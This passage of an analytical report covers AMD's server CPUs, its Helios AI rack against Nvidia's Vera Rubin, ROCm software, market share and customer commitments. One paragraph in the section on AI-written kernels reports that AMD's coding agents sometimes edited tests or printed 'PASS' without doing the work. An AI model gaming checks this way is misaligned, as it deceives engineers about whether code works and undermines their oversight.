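The forecast also requires much higher prices per chip or much faster growth in shipments. If shipments keep growing 20% a year, the average price would have to rise 25% a year for revenue to grow 50%, and it would triple in five years. AMD's third-quarter results show that prices can rise this fast for a while, especially as core counts increase, but this would be much harder to sustain once supply catches up. Shipments could also grow faster than 20%, since shortages held them back in 2026.

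AMD wants more than half of this market. That share would bring in at least $110 billion a year, three times the company's total revenue in 2025.

### Arm, Intel and double orders

Even if the market grows as AMD expects, much of it could go to Arm-based chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design their own Arm server CPUs, which lets them avoid paying AMD's margin. Shipments of Arm servers nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, according to TweakTown's *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record* (2026). Mercury's comparison of AMD with Intel leaves out Arm chips, so it can show AMD gaining share even while x86 loses ground to Arm.

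Arm-based machines accounted for more than 45% of server revenue by June, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue* (Shilov, 2026). That overstates Arm's share of CPU spending, because the price of a server includes its GPUs. Much of the revenue comes from Nvidia's AI racks, which use Nvidia's own Arm-based CPUs. AMD cannot sell head-node processors for those racks, however good its Venice chips are. Nvidia's Vera CPU also competes with AMD's EPYC in servers that run AI agents.

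Su says large cloud companies will use both x86 and Arm processors, and that those with their own designs still buy many x86 chips because different work suits different CPUs. OpenAI's choice of EPYC for its custom accelerators supports this, as does the large amount of x86 software that companies would have to adapt and test before moving it to Arm. Cloud companies have already done that for many of their own services, so AMD's position is probably safer with enterprises than with cloud companies.

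Intel is also recovering faster than its falling share of shipments suggests. Its data center revenue grew 59% in the second quarter, and it has signed 10 long-term supply agreements, including one with Google, Martin reported. The same calculation used for AMD puts Intel's shipment growth at only about 8%, so most of its revenue growth must have come from higher prices, more expensive models or other products. If Intel's server CPU revenue grew 59% and AMD's grew a little over 70%, AMD's share of revenue rose by only about two percentage points in a year, compared with almost seven in the year to the first quarter.

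Intel has its own factories and can move production between product lines. It shifted capacity from PC to server processors in 2025, according to HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share*. Weak PC sales may let it do so again. McCarron said in November that both companies' results pointed to a drop of more than 20% in PC processor shipments in the fourth quarter, Lilly reported. More Intel supply would make it harder for AMD to keep raising prices or win customers who cannot get enough Xeons.

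Shortages can also make demand look larger than it is. A buyer that needs 10,000 processors and expects to receive only half its order may ask for 20,000, or place the same order with both AMD and Intel. When supply improves, it cancels what it does not need. AMD is exposed to this because its customers can usually cancel orders cheaply.

AMD reported record enterprise "sell-through", meaning sales by distributors and server makers to the final customers, which is some evidence that chips are not piling up in warehouses. There is no similar measure for cloud companies, which buy in larger quantities and had more reason to secure chips early. AMD expects supply to improve in 2027. If it does, buyers will have less reason to order more than they need, so their orders should be a better guide to demand than 2026 orders were.

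## How does AMD's Helios system work, and how does it perform against Nvidia's?

Venice also runs inside Helios, the rack AMD built to compete with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. All 72 GPUs in a Helios rack can work on one model together. AMD's previous generation could link only eight this closely, according to *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026). By its published specifications, Helios has more memory than Nvidia's rack and about the same speed. But the main direct comparisons of the two come from AMD, and Helios has been hard to manufacture.

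### Scale-up and scale-out

GPUs that share a model have very little time to exchange partial results. Suppose a model has 60 layers, the GPUs exchange results twice per layer, and each user should receive 100 tokens a second. Each token then requires 120 exchanges in 10 milliseconds, which leaves about 83 microseconds for each exchange and the computation that goes with it. A slow link would quickly use up that time.

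Engineers call the links inside such a group of GPUs scale-up and the links between groups scale-out. In Helios, the scale-up group is the whole rack. Each GPU can send 1.8 terabytes a second to the others in its rack, according to Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They expect most buyers to install two network cards per GPU for traffic between racks. Together, those cards can send 0.2 terabytes a second, a ninth as much. Operators therefore try to keep the exchanges within each layer inside one rack and use scale-out links for less frequent transfers, such as combining the results of a training step across many racks.

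Fast scale-up links also help with mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest models. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, has 256 experts per layer. Spreading them across 64 GPUs instead of eight reduces the number on each GPU from 32 to four. That leaves more memory on each GPU for users' conversations, and each time a GPU reads an expert's weights, it can apply them to tokens from more users. Nvidia reports up to 2.28 times as much output per GPU from this technique, called wide expert parallelism. The technique needs fast links because a token's experts are often on other GPUs.

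### Inside the rack

A Helios rack has 18 compute trays, each with four MI455X GPUs and one Venice CPU. Six more trays hold 12 Broadcom switches. Every GPU connects to every switch, so data passes through only one switch between any two GPUs in the rack. Pensando cards handle the traffic that leaves the rack.

Most of the Helios figures below come from the rack specification AMD published in July. The core count per CPU and the scale-up bandwidth come from AMD's developer blog, and each GPU's memory size and bandwidth come from Shan and colleagues. The Nvidia figures combine Shan and colleagues' numbers for each GPU, Nvidia's specifications and the percentage leads AMD claims.

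| | AMD Helios | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 MI455X | 72 Rubin |
| CPUs | 18 Venice, up to 256 cores each | 36 Vera, 88 cores each |
| HBM4 memory per GPU | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM4 memory per rack | 31 TB | 21 TB |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 23.3 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Peak 4-bit compute per rack | 2.9 exaflops | about 2.5 exaflops |
| Peak 8-bit compute per rack | 1.4 exaflops | about 1.3 exaflops |
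| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 260 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
| Maximum scale-out bandwidth, both directions | 43 TB/s | about 29 TB/s |
| Cooling | Liquid | Liquid |

An exaflop here is a billion billion arithmetic operations a second. AI companies increasingly store each model weight in four bits instead of eight or sixteen because the weights then take less memory and less time to read.

Helios has one large advantage over Nvidia's rack, which is 50% more memory capacity. Its memory bandwidth is only 6% higher. Helios leads in scale-out networking only if it has three network cards per GPU, and with two the racks are about equal. Its compute lead depends on which Nvidia figure one uses. When Nvidia announced its rack in January 2026, it also quoted 3.6 exaflops for inference, which relies on a compression feature in the chip and would put Nvidia 24% ahead.

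AMD's specification omits power consumption, an important figure because electricity often limits how many racks a data center can install.

The MI455X has eight compute dies made on TSMC's 2-nanometer process, while Rubin uses an older 3-nanometer process. Shan and colleagues count 3,470 square millimeters of logic silicon in the MI455X package, more than in any other chip on sale. Yet the MI455X's peak 8-bit compute is only 14% higher than Rubin's. They attribute the small gap to Nvidia's better GPU design.

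### How many GPUs does a model need?

GPU memory has to hold the model's weights and a record of every conversation in progress. This record, the key-value cache, stores intermediate results for each token so that the GPUs do not have to compute them again. If W is the memory for the weights, K the memory per conversation, S the number of simultaneous conversations and M the memory per GPU, the number of GPUs is

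(W + S × K) ÷ M, rounded up.

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take 671 GB at one byte each. Shan and colleagues estimate that 8,192 tokens of conversation take about 290 MB in this model. In SemiAnalysis's recordings of its own coding agents, the median input was 140,000 tokens, which would need about 5 GB.

| Simultaneous conversations | Memory needed | GPUs with 432 GB | GPUs with 288 GB |
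|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 676 GB | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 1,171 GB | 3 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 5,671 GB | 14 | 20 |

With 1,000 agents, the conversations take more than seven times as much memory as the model. Real systems also need working space, and they can move idle conversations to CPU memory, so the table's figures are only rough estimates.

Needing 30% fewer GPUs does not cut costs by 30%, even at the same price per GPU, because fuller memory takes longer to read. An MI455X takes 18.5 milliseconds to read all 432 GB of its memory once, compared with 13.1 milliseconds for Rubin's 288 GB. If every new token requires a full read, each user gets at most 54 tokens a second on a full MI455X and 76 on a full Rubin. The extra memory is therefore most useful to operators that want to serve many long conversations cheaply and can accept a lower speed for each.

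Small models and short conversations gain little from the extra memory. StorageReview notes that 288 GB is enough for a model with up to 520 billion parameters, which works out to about four bits per parameter. For such uses, AMD introduced a cheaper chip, the MI450X, on November 12. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reports that it has 288 GB of memory but the same main compute and bandwidth as the MI455X. It gets that bandwidth from eight memory stacks instead of 12, so each stack has to run 50% faster. AMD has not announced the chip's price, and the cost of faster memory may offset part of the saving.

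Recommendation systems, which choose posts and ads, also need less GPU memory. Most of Meta's MI455 orders are for a smaller version with half the compute dies and a third of the memory, according to Shan and colleagues. They argue that this version is a poor choice for large language models and that Meta's AI lab will prefer Nvidia's Rubin.

Physics simulations usually need 64-bit arithmetic, which the MI450X barely supports. AMD makes the MI430X for these simulations and expects it to be available in 2027. AMD calls the whole family the MI400 series, but some of its customer agreements refer to the "MI450 series".

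### AMD's claims about Helios

AMD claims a 15% lead over Nvidia's Vera Rubin on two measures. Its rack specification compares theoretical peak 4-bit compute, which no real program reaches. At its July launch event, AMD also claimed up to 15% more tokens per second per GPU, TechFinitive reported. Neither figure measures output per watt, which a buyer with a limited electricity supply would need to know.

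AMD also advertises up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's rack. That is an estimate for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output per request, according to a footnote in AMD's launch announcement. AMD estimated the output of both racks at low, medium and high speeds per user, then divided it by its own projection of each rack's hourly GPU price. If Helios produced 15% more tokens, its hourly price would have to be about 12% lower than Nvidia's to give 30% more tokens per dollar. With equal output, it would have to be 23% lower.

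In October, AMD measured the MI455X at 21,333 tokens a second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1, using a test from MLPerf, an industry benchmark run by the nonprofit MLCommons. AMD claimed a lead of up to 30% over Nvidia's published Vera Rubin result. That lead implies about 16,400 tokens a second for each Rubin GPU. The October result is better evidence than the July estimate because AMD ran the chip, but Peddie points out that it was a laboratory measurement and not an official MLPerf submission. AMD also used the "offline" test, in which the system has all the requests from the start and can process them in any order. The result therefore measures total output, not how quickly a user gets an answer.

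Software updates could erase a 30% lead. Nvidia has improved some of its MLPerf results by up to 1.6 times since the previous round through software alone, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

AMD's largest performance claim is that its new chip has 34 times the token output of its own older flagship, the MI355X, on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The improvement ranges from 4 to 34 times and is largest at high speeds per user, according to xpu.pub's *Ain't Too Proud*. Memory bandwidth per GPU rose only 2.9 times. The 34-fold figure probably comes from a speed that the MI355X could barely reach, where even a modest output from the new chip looks large by comparison.

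These claims are about inference. For training, the most recent public evidence favors Nvidia. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, reports that Nvidia led every test in November's MLPerf Training round and was the only company with results on all of them. NVIDIA (2026) also reports that Vera Rubin trained models up to twice as fast as Nvidia's previous rack.

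### Independent results for the MI355X

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that measures how many tokens different chips produce and at what cost. As of late September 2026, the benchmark did not list the MI455X, so the best independent evidence on AMD's GPUs is about the MI355X, which AMD sells in servers of eight.

In September's MLPerf Inference round, AMD had the highest total output on DeepSeek-R1, using 512 MI355X GPUs. Nvidia's largest systems in the comparison had 288 GPUs, so AMD would have led even if each of its GPUs had been only 57% as fast as Nvidia's. Still, the result shows that AMD can run a large cluster well. HardverFokusz.hu reported that AMD's system was faster than Nvidia's GB200 on Llama 2 70B, a smaller and older model, while Nvidia's newer GB300 led on GPT-OSS 120B. Vera Rubin, the Nvidia rack that Helios competes with, was 95% faster than the GB300.

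SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* is more useful because it compares costs at different speeds per user. The table shows some of its 2026 results. The B200 and B300 are Nvidia GPUs of the generation before Rubin, and the GB300 NVL72 is a rack with 72 GPUs.

| Model | Nvidia system | Result for the MI355X |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | B200 | Up to 40% cheaper per token |
| GLM 5.3, with AMD's own software | GB300 NVL72 | Better performance per dollar at some speeds |
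| Kimi K3, with AMD's own software | GB300 NVL72 | Better performance per dollar at some speeds |
| GLM 5.3, with SGLang | B200 and B300 | Up to five times as expensive per token at 150 tokens a second per user |
| Qwen3.5, with SGLang | GB300 NVL72 | A 20-fold gap in Nvidia's favor |

SGLang is a popular open-source program for serving models, and it runs on both companies' chips. AMD's MI355X is competitive when AMD has tuned the software for a model and users don't need very high speeds, but it falls far behind if either condition isn't met. SemiAnalysis calculates that for GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens a second, Nvidia's chips would be cheaper to use even if AMD gave its chips away, because the buyer would still pay for electricity and the rest of the data center.

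Helios should help most at these high speeds, because operators can spread a model over 72 linked GPUs instead of eight. But they also need software that can divide the work among the GPUs.

### CUDA and ROCm

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. A developer writes a small program called a kernel, for example to multiply two tables of numbers, and CUDA translates it into instructions for the chip. CUDA also comes with libraries of ready-made kernels and with tools for finding errors and moving data between GPUs. Nvidia released it in 2007, and researchers and companies have built on it since.

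Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that calls the right kernels, so they never write CUDA code themselves. PyTorch can also call kernels from ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, so many models run on AMD's chips with few or no changes.

Running a model fast and correctly is harder. A kernel that works well on one chip can be slow on another, and large AI companies have written many of their own for Nvidia's GPUs. A company that switches to AMD has to rewrite and test those kernels and train its engineers on new tools. This costs less per chip for a company that buys 100,000 GPUs than for one that buys 100, which is one reason AMD's AI sales depend so much on large customers.

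Errors can also be hard to notice. In one AMD setup, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 80% on a set of school math problems when it handled 64 requests at once, compared with about 94% at other loads, according to Shan and colleagues. A user would simply have received more wrong answers. AMD blamed rare numerical problems in its kernels and did not prioritize a fix.

ROCm has improved quickly. SemiAnalysis found that an MI355X produced about 20 tokens a second when DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model, and 2,256 after 26 days of software work. This hundredfold gain reflects the poor starting point as much as the work of AMD's engineers, but it shows how much a GPU's performance depends on software. SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of catching Nvidia in AI chips. Shan and colleagues now give it a "great chance", provided it can solve its manufacturing problems and give its programmers enough GPUs.

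The MI455X has a different instruction set from the MI355X. It runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's chips do, instead of 64, and its memory layout is closer to Nvidia's. These changes should eventually make Nvidia code easier to adapt, but for now AMD has to rewrite many of its own kernels and maintain software for both generations.

In July, the MI455X's software could run several large models on small groups of GPUs but did not yet support wide expert parallelism, the technique that makes the best use of a 72-GPU rack. Shan and colleagues also found that AMD had missed its July target for automated nightly tests on the new chip. AMD's October measurement suggests the software has since improved, at least for DeepSeek-R1.

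### Can AI write the missing code?

AI agents could make CUDA less important because they are well suited to writing kernels. An agent can write a kernel, check its output, measure its speed and try again. In July AMD launched ROCm.ai, a set of tools that helps coding agents such as Claude and Codex program its GPUs. AMD and Anthropic are also using Claude to improve ROCm. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's own inference software running on AMD chips.

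AMD's kernel-writing agent, GEAK, made one model run about 22% faster on the MI355X. Such agents sometimes cheat, so AMD had to stop them from editing the tests or printing "PASS" without doing the work. AMD now also measures the speed of the whole system before it accepts a new kernel.

Each agent needs GPUs to test its code, and AMD does not have enough of them for its own programmers. Shan and colleagues wrote in July that AMD was adding 2,000 MI355X chips that month and 6,000 more GPUs later in the year. Even then, Nvidia would have more than ten times as many for internal development. They also reported that AMD's managers had taken GPUs from a team working on vLLM, another widely used program for serving models, which set back its testing.

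Nvidia can use the same AI tools, so the tools do not give AMD a lead in software. They mainly make it easier to leave CUDA, which should help AMD but also Google, Amazon and other AI chip designers. The largest AI laboratories will probably benefit first because they have the best models and the most engineers. A smaller company that wants a new model to work on release day still has good reason to choose Nvidia.

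### From announcement to first shipments

AMD announced Helios in June 2025 and showed it at an industry summit that October. Over the following months, memory bandwidth per GPU rose from 19.6 to 23.3 terabytes a second, based on the earlier figure Tom's Hardware reported in 2025. AMD also dropped a plan to give each GPU up to a terabyte of slower, cheaper memory, probably because memory was scarce.

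Reports differed on when Helios would arrive. The Next Web expected only engineering samples in the second half of 2026, with mass production from the second quarter of 2027. AMD launched Helios on July 23, 2026, and told reporters it was in full production and would ship in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). The server maker Supermicro began shipping Helios systems in early November. OpenAI planned to bring its first racks online in the fourth quarter and add more at a faster pace during 2027.

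The first shipments came earlier than The Next Web expected, but that does not mean AMD can build large numbers of racks smoothly. In July, Shan and colleagues described a slow start to production, for three main reasons:

- **Cables:** The trays contain many short cables, including 1,728 on the switch side, and workers can damage or misconnect each one. Nvidia had similar trouble with an earlier rack and removed the cables from Vera Rubin's trays, too late for AMD to copy the change.
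- **Weak signals:** AMD's chips struggle to send data through the copper wiring at the back of the rack. Up to 85% of the links need a retimer, a chip that cleans up the signal and sends it on. That adds more than 550 retimers per rack, which cost money, use power and need individual tuning.
- **Unreliable wiring:** The copper wiring itself, which has more than 10,000 pairs of wires per rack, also had reliability problems.

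The switches are a weakness of the design, but they did not cause the slow start. AMD has no scale-up switch of its own and depends on Broadcom's Ethernet switches, whose capacity does not divide evenly among 72 GPUs, so about 16% of it goes unused. AMD runs UALink, an open standard for connecting AI chips, over these Ethernet switches because dedicated UALink switches were not ready. In June, *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (Shilov, 2026) warned that Ethernet could hold back performance. But open standards let customers choose other suppliers as more switches become available, whereas Nvidia's NVLink ties them to Nvidia.

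### The MI500 and faster answers

AMD plans to release the MI500 series in 2027 in a system called Helios 500, with new CPUs code-named Verano and new Pensando networking. Shan and colleagues expect the system to link 256 GPUs across three racks. Copper wires carry fast signals only a short distance, so AMD may have to use optical links, which would be new for its AI systems. The MI600 series is due in 2028. With a new generation every year, AMD has little time to fix one rack's manufacturing problems before it has to start building the next.

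Adding more GPUs won't necessarily give each user very fast answers, because the chips still have to read weights from HBM for every token. Cerebras, a California company, instead makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps data in on-chip memory, which is much faster than HBM but holds far less.

In July, AMD and Cerebras announced that they would combine their systems. Shan and colleagues expect the two to divide each request, with Helios processing the question, which takes a lot of computation, and Cerebras producing the answer, which depends on memory speed. Helios would then have to send the conversation's key-value cache to the Cerebras machine. This transfer would take about 3 milliseconds for 8,192 tokens in DeepSeek-R1 over one of AMD's 800-gigabit network cards, and about 50 milliseconds for an agent with 140,000 tokens. Nvidia has a similar product, the Groq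 3 LPX, which it builds into its own racks.

AMD bought Taalas, a Canadian startup that builds a model's weights directly into a chip's circuits, so the chip does not have to fetch them from separate memory. This can make answers extremely fast and cheap to produce, but each new model requires a new chip. The approach therefore suits a popular model that a company expects to use for a long time, while Helios can switch to a new model as soon as the software is ready.

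## How large is AMD next to Nvidia in AI chips?

In 2026, Nvidia's data center revenue was about 13 times AMD's. In AI accelerators alone, the ratio was probably between 20 and 30 to 1. News reports often call AMD Nvidia's closest rival. This is accurate for graphics processing units, and the Reuters report on KSL limits the phrase to those, but Google's custom chips also supply several times as much computing power as AMD's.

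### Data center revenue in matching quarters

The table pairs each AMD quarter with the closest Nvidia quarter, which ends about four weeks later. AMD's third-quarter figures come from *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and Nvidia's come from the results it published in August (Nvidia, 2026) and November.

| Quarter | AMD Data Center revenue | Change from a year earlier | Nvidia Data Center revenue | Change from a year earlier | Nvidia ÷ AMD |
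|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD to June 27, Nvidia to July 26 | $6.7 billion | +107% | $89.0 billion | +117% | 13.2 |
| AMD to September 26, Nvidia to October 25 | $8.5 billion | +97% | $107.6 billion | +110% | 12.6 |

Nvidia's quarter ends later than AMD's, which makes Nvidia look slightly larger because its sales are rising fast. If Nvidia sold at a steady rate within each quarter, its revenue from June 28 to September 26 was about $102 billion, or 12 times AMD's.

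Nvidia grew faster than AMD in both quarters. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* reports that Nvidia's data center revenue was $51.2 billion in the October quarter of 2025. That was 11.8 times AMD's. Over the following year, AMD added $4.2 billion of quarterly revenue and Nvidia added $56 billion. Nvidia's increase in the latest three months alone was more than twice the revenue of AMD's whole Data Center segment.

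AMD has recently begun to grow faster than Nvidia. Its Data Center revenue rose 27% from the second quarter to the third, compared with 21% for Nvidia. For the following quarter, AMD forecast total revenue of about $17 billion, up 27%. Nvidia forecast $130 billion, up 12% even with an extra week in the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). AMD's forecast depends on Helios and Venice production increasing as planned.

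### Accelerators alone

The two data center figures cover different products. AMD's includes server CPUs, and Nvidia's includes the switches and cables that connect its chips.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chip sales, estimates that computing products made up 80% to 85% of Nvidia's data center revenue in recent years. At that share, they would have brought in $71 billion to $76 billion in the quarter to July. Most of that is from GPUs, but it also includes some CPUs, software and cloud services.

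S&P Global estimates that AMD's GPU revenue was $2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that AMD's Instinct GPUs brought in $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion in the same quarter of 2025. If the rest of AMD's data center segment then grew 70%, the rate AMD gave for EPYC, GPU revenue in the 2026 quarter would be $2.6 billion to $3.4 billion. Nvidia's accelerator revenue would then be 21 to 29 times AMD's, and AMD would have 3% to 5% of the two companies' combined total.

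The third quarter is harder to estimate because AMD said only that server sales "more than doubled". If everything except GPUs exactly doubled, GPU revenue was at most about $4.7 billion, and Nvidia sold at least 18 times as much.

In the third quarter of 2025 the ratio was between 18 and 29, so AMD has roughly kept its share of a market that has about doubled. In August, Morgan (2026) similarly argued in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully* that AMD was getting its proportional share of the growth without taking any of Nvidia's.

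### Google, Broadcom and Amazon

Google and Amazon mostly use their own AI chips or rent them out, so revenue is a poor way to compare them with AMD. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares computing power in "H100-equivalents". It divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The table shows shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025 on this measure, from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

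| Chip designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of these five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) supplied more than four times as much computing power as AMD's GPUs. AMD and Amazon were nearly tied. Epoch AI's estimates are usually uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so Amazon may well have been ahead.

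Nvidia was 13 times AMD's size on this measure, a much smaller gap than in accelerator revenue. AMD apparently charges less per unit of peak computing power, but its weaker software can leave more of that power unused.

Google was still far ahead of AMD in 2026. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Broadcom shipped Google about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter. They had the computing power of 2 million H100s, up from 1 million in the second quarter. AMD's estimated GPU revenue in the second quarter would have paid for roughly 90,000 to 140,000 MI355X chips at Epoch AI's price of $25,000 to $30,000 each. An MI355X equals about two and a half H100s on paper, so Google received three to five times as much computing power that quarter as AMD sold.

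Broadcom also profits from these chips. Google designs the TPU's overall architecture, and Broadcom turns it into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. VoxBooster lists Broadcom's AI revenue as $8.4 billion in its first fiscal quarter of 2026. AMD's entire Data Center segment, including CPUs, had revenue of $5.8 billion in the first calendar quarter. Broadcom's figure includes networking chips, but the company sells far more AI hardware than AMD.

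AMD's AI chip business is probably larger than Amazon's in dollar terms. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of 2025 and cites a cost of about $4,000 each. That comes to about $1.3 billion a quarter, compared with AMD's estimated $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion in the third quarter. But Amazon designs Trainium itself and pays roughly what it costs to make, while AMD's prices include a profit.

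AMD therefore ranks second only if the comparison is limited to companies that sell general-purpose GPUs. Even there, it faces growing competition from custom chips. In April, Epoch AI (2026) noted that Broadcom planned to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. In September, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said Google's TPU sales business was twice the size of the nearest hyperscaler's, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). AI labs that want an alternative to Nvidia can now consider Google as well as AMD.

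Custom chips are also growing faster than GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) cites a forecast that their shipments will grow 44.6% in 2026, compared with 16.1% for GPUs sold on the open market. One analyst expects Google to be able to build more accelerators in 2028 than Nvidia sells (Shilov, 2026, *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*). That forecast compares chip counts, and chips can differ greatly in power and price.

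### Gross margins and a possible price war

Nvidia had a non-GAAP gross margin of 74.9% in its October quarter, compared with 56% for AMD in the third quarter. Both companies expect lower margins next quarter, 71–72% for Nvidia and about 55% for AMD. These margins are company-wide, and AMD's figure includes PC and console chips. AMD's AI products have slightly lower margins than its company average, so the gap in accelerators is probably wider.

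Nvidia's size also lets it spend more on development while keeping more profit. Nvidia reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion in the October quarter, which was more than AMD's Data Center revenue but only 8% of Nvidia's revenue. AMD's operating expenses were about $4.4 billion, or a third of its revenue. GAAP operating profit was 67% of revenue at Nvidia and 21% at AMD.

Morgan expects the competition to turn into a price war that AMD can win. He predicts that Nvidia, AMD and the makers of custom chips will each eventually have about a third of the market. AMD caught up with Intel in server processors after Intel fell behind in manufacturing, but Nvidia buys from the same manufacturer as AMD and has more room to cut prices. If its costs stayed the same, Nvidia could lower its prices by about 43% before its gross margin fell to AMD's level.

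Nvidia has little reason to cut prices yet. A 10% cut across its data center products would cost it almost $11 billion a quarter, more than the quarterly revenue of AMD's whole Data Center segment. As long as AMD stays small, Nvidia earns more by keeping its prices high and losing a few orders.

### Why large buyers want a second supplier

SiliconANGLE's *AMD more than doubles its data center revenue* (2026) calls AMD a "secondary supplier" of AI chips. That can be a good position because a few large companies buy most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Each is big enough to negotiate with Nvidia and to pay engineers to adapt its own software to another chip.

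A company that buys Nvidia's chips could save money by moving some of its spending to AMD, even if AMD's chips are worse. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year on Nvidia's chips and moves $1 billion of that to AMD, and Nvidia offers 5% off the remaining $9 billion to avoid losing more. The discount saves the company $450 million. If AMD's chips do 20% less work per dollar, the company loses $200 million of value, and it might spend another $100 million on software. That leaves it $150 million ahead.

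Most of that gain comes from cheaper Nvidia chips, so the company has no reason to make AMD its main supplier. It only needs to buy enough from AMD to make its threat to leave Nvidia believable. Spending a second billion dollars on AMD chips would lose the company another $200 million of value and might not get it a larger discount from Nvidia. To win more than a small share of such a company's orders, AMD has to offer chips that are worth buying even without the Nvidia discount.

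A second supplier also helps when chips are scarce, because a buyer can keep expanding if one supplier's new rack is late or faulty. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Microsoft uses AMD's MI300X alongside Nvidia's GPUs partly to diversify its supply, the International Business Times reported.

AMD and Nvidia share many suppliers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers three components that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all need: advanced wafers and packaging from TSMC, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If an earthquake stopped TSMC's factories, buying from AMD as well as Nvidia would not help much. AMD's MI455X uses a newer TSMC process, which reduces the competition for wafers, but it also has more memory, so an HBM shortage could hurt AMD more.

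Nvidia can also reserve much more of this supply. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. AMD's total revenue in 2025 was less than $35 billion. According to Morgan, Su told analysts in August that AMD had secured slightly more wafers, packaging materials and HBM than it needed for its 2027 plans.

The largest companies can also use their own chips instead of Nvidia's. Google had more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to its TPUs, according to Epoch AI, and Amazon has Trainium. AMD has therefore depended on only some of the hyperscalers for its GPU sales. Estimates from 2024 attribute most of those sales to Meta and Microsoft, which are now developing their own chips too.

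### What is one percent of the market worth?

According to StatementDog, Su said on the August call that AMD expects the market for data center accelerators to grow more than 45% a year and reach about $1.4 trillion in 2030. Growth of exactly 45% a year would put the market at about $218 billion in 2025 and $317 billion in 2026.

The market may already be ahead of that path. Nvidia's computing products brought in roughly $86 billion to $91 billion in the October quarter, or about $350 billion at an annual rate. The market could therefore grow more slowly than 45% a year and still reach $1.4 trillion, although customers would have to keep increasing their spending for another four years.

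One percentage point of a $1.4 trillion market is $14 billion a year. S&P Global estimates that AMD's GPU revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $11 billion a year. At a gross margin of 55%, each percentage point of the market would add $7.7 billion a year in gross profit.

AMD's long-term targets, published in November 2025, call for AI revenue to grow more than 80% a year over three to five years, but do not include a share of the accelerator market. VoxBooster cites an estimate of $7 billion to $8 billion for Instinct revenue in 2025, about 3% to 4% of the implied market. Five years of 80% growth would raise that revenue to between $132 billion and $151 billion, or 9% to 11% of the market AMD expects in 2030.

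If AMD kept its 2025 share, its accelerator revenue would reach $45 billion to $51 billion in 2030, more than the company's total revenue in 2025. The remaining $87 billion to $100 billion would have to come from buyers that would otherwise choose Nvidia or a custom chip.

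## Which customers have committed to AMD's AI chips, and to how much?

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have agreed to deploy up to 14 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs between them, measured by the electric power the equipment draws. One analyst estimates that each gigawatt would bring AMD $15 billion in revenue. At that rate, the full 14 gigawatts would bring in about $210 billion, six times AMD's total revenue in 2025. But only the first three gigawatts have start dates, and AMD had received almost none of this revenue by the end of the second quarter of 2026.

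The table lists the main agreements. The terms come from AMD's announcements, and the progress updates come mainly from Kovar's report of Su's remarks on the November 3 earnings call.

| Customer | Date | Size | Chips | Start | Firmness | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 6, 2025 | 6 gigawatts | MI450 series first, then later generations | Second half of 2026 | Definitive agreement; only the first gigawatt has a date | First racks online |
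| Oracle | October 14, 2025 | 50,000 GPUs at first | MI450 series | Third quarter of 2026, expanding from 2027 | First phase only; no total | First racks online |
| Meta | February 24, 2026 | Up to 6 gigawatts | Custom MI450-based GPU first, then later generations | Second half of 2026 | Definitive agreement for "up to" this amount; only the first gigawatt has a date | First racks online, at least partly for tests |
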